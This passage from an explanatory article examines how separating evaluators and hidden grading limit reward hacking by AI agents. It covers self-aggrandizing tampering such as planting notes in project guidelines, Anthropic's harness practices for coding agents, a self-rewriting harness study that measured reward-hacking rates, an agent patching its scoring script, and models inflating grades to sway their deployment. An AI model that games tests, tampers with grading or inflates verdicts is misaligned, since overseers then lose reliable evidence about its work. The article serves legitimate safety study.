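The other assumption is that tampering changes the scores of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise only their own score *self-aggrandizing*. In the payment example, suppose that editing the file adds 5 only when the supervisor is rating that same edit. If the agent edits the file half the time, the edit averages 2.5, which is more than the repair's 0.6. If it edits the file less than 12% of the time, the edit averages less than 0.6 and the repair still scores higher. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method might still work as long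 as the agent rarely takes self-aggrandizing actions.

An agent that sets its own milestones could naturally take such actions. For example, it might add a note to the shop's project guidelines saying that short lists of tests are good practice. If the supervisor relies on the guidelines, the note raises approval for short lists in particular, and decoupling doesn't cancel that effect. Even without tampering, the method discourages easy milestones only if the supervisor can recognise them.

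### Separate evaluators for coding agents

Developers of coding agents already separate some of these roles when they run trained models on long projects. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how the company dealt with agents that started a new session, saw that earlier sessions had made progress, and concluded too early that the project was finished.

Anthropic's remedy was to fix the milestones before coding began. In a project to build a copy of the chat website claude.ai, the model's first session listed more than 200 features with steps for testing each one, and marked them all as failing. Later sessions worked through the list. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Anthropic told the agent it was "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". AI Engineer (2026), the website of a conference on building AI systems, adds that the team stored the list as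 JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

These measures make changes to the list less likely but not impossible. The coding agent in the payment module can't edit the shop's acceptance tests at all, which is much safer when its reward depends on passing them.

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later system with three roles. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the software, and an evaluator checks it. Before each stage of work, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. One stage of a project to build a video game maker had 27 criteria. Once the stage is built, the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would, and the stage fails if any score falls below a set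 threshold.

This arrangement checks for low goals and loose tests before work starts, and for lenient verdicts afterwards. But language models still do all the checking. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The developer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions several times. Even then, the evaluator missed some faults in features it hadn't tested thoroughly. Anthropic argues for a separate evaluator mainly on practical grounds. It found that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

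The full system's game maker worked, while in the single agent's version the characters didn't respond to the controls. But the full system cost more than 20 times as much and also had a planner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. With a newer model, Anthropic found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the generator could already do reliably. It still helped on harder tasks, such as building a music program, where it found that the record button captured no sound.

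These are a developer's observations from a few projects, and nobody trained the models on the evaluator's verdicts. They are useful evidence that model judges start out lenient, but they don't show whether the evaluator would stay strict once a generator had learned from thousands of its verdicts.

### Hidden grades for agents that rewrite themselves

An agent's *harness*, the code that manages its prompts, memory and search, can also change in response to grades. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that repeatedly rewrites the harness of an AI research agent without changing the model inside it.

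In each round, an outer agent proposes a rewrite of an agent's code. The rewritten agent works on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget, using visible scores, and chooses one solution for each task. The system grades those solutions on hidden data and keeps the rewrite only if its average grade beats the best so far. An agent therefore can't get its code kept just by raising the visible scores. Over eight days and 99 proposals, the system accepted seven rewrites, and the best average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

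Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on a type of task the system hadn't used for selection. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and they saw only how fast each program ran on its own. The researchers put the programs into the training code of three larger models and checked how much of the speed-up remained. They counted reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases for the original agent, 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the final one. The rate was also 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed by hand.

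The fall from 55% to 32% is encouraging because no part of the grade measured reward hacking. But it is a drop from 21 cases to 12 in a single line of agents, and the final agent leads the hand-built one by only three cases.

The study doesn't identify which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is an instruction that the final version adds to every prompt for writing code, reminding the model that hidden data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. A developer could add that instruction without any self-rewriting. Another change, a rule against picking solutions that scored high by luck, can't explain much, because it never altered which solution the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on the agent's test runs.

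The results also don't show how much the hidden grades contributed. A matching run that selected rewrites by their visible scores would help answer that, especially if researchers repeated both versions several times.

The hidden grading wasn't fully beyond the agent's reach either. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case if any case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But a system that can repair its scoring script could also damage it, and would have a reason to keep any damage that raised its grade.

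### Grades that bring no reward

All of these separations try to stop an agent from gaining reward through the verdict. But a model might still have a reason to influence a verdict that earns it no reward. Africa and Ting warn that a model could inflate its grades to influence its deployment, gain people's trust, or affect the choice of future training data. They add that their own experiment couldn't detect this.

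Researchers could look for such behaviour by asking a model to grade the same work several times. They would tell it, at random, either that the grade will help decide whether the company deploys the model or that nobody will use the grade. Higher grades in the first case would suggest that the model is responding to the consequences. Equal grades would be less informative, because a model that recognised the test could give the same grade every time.
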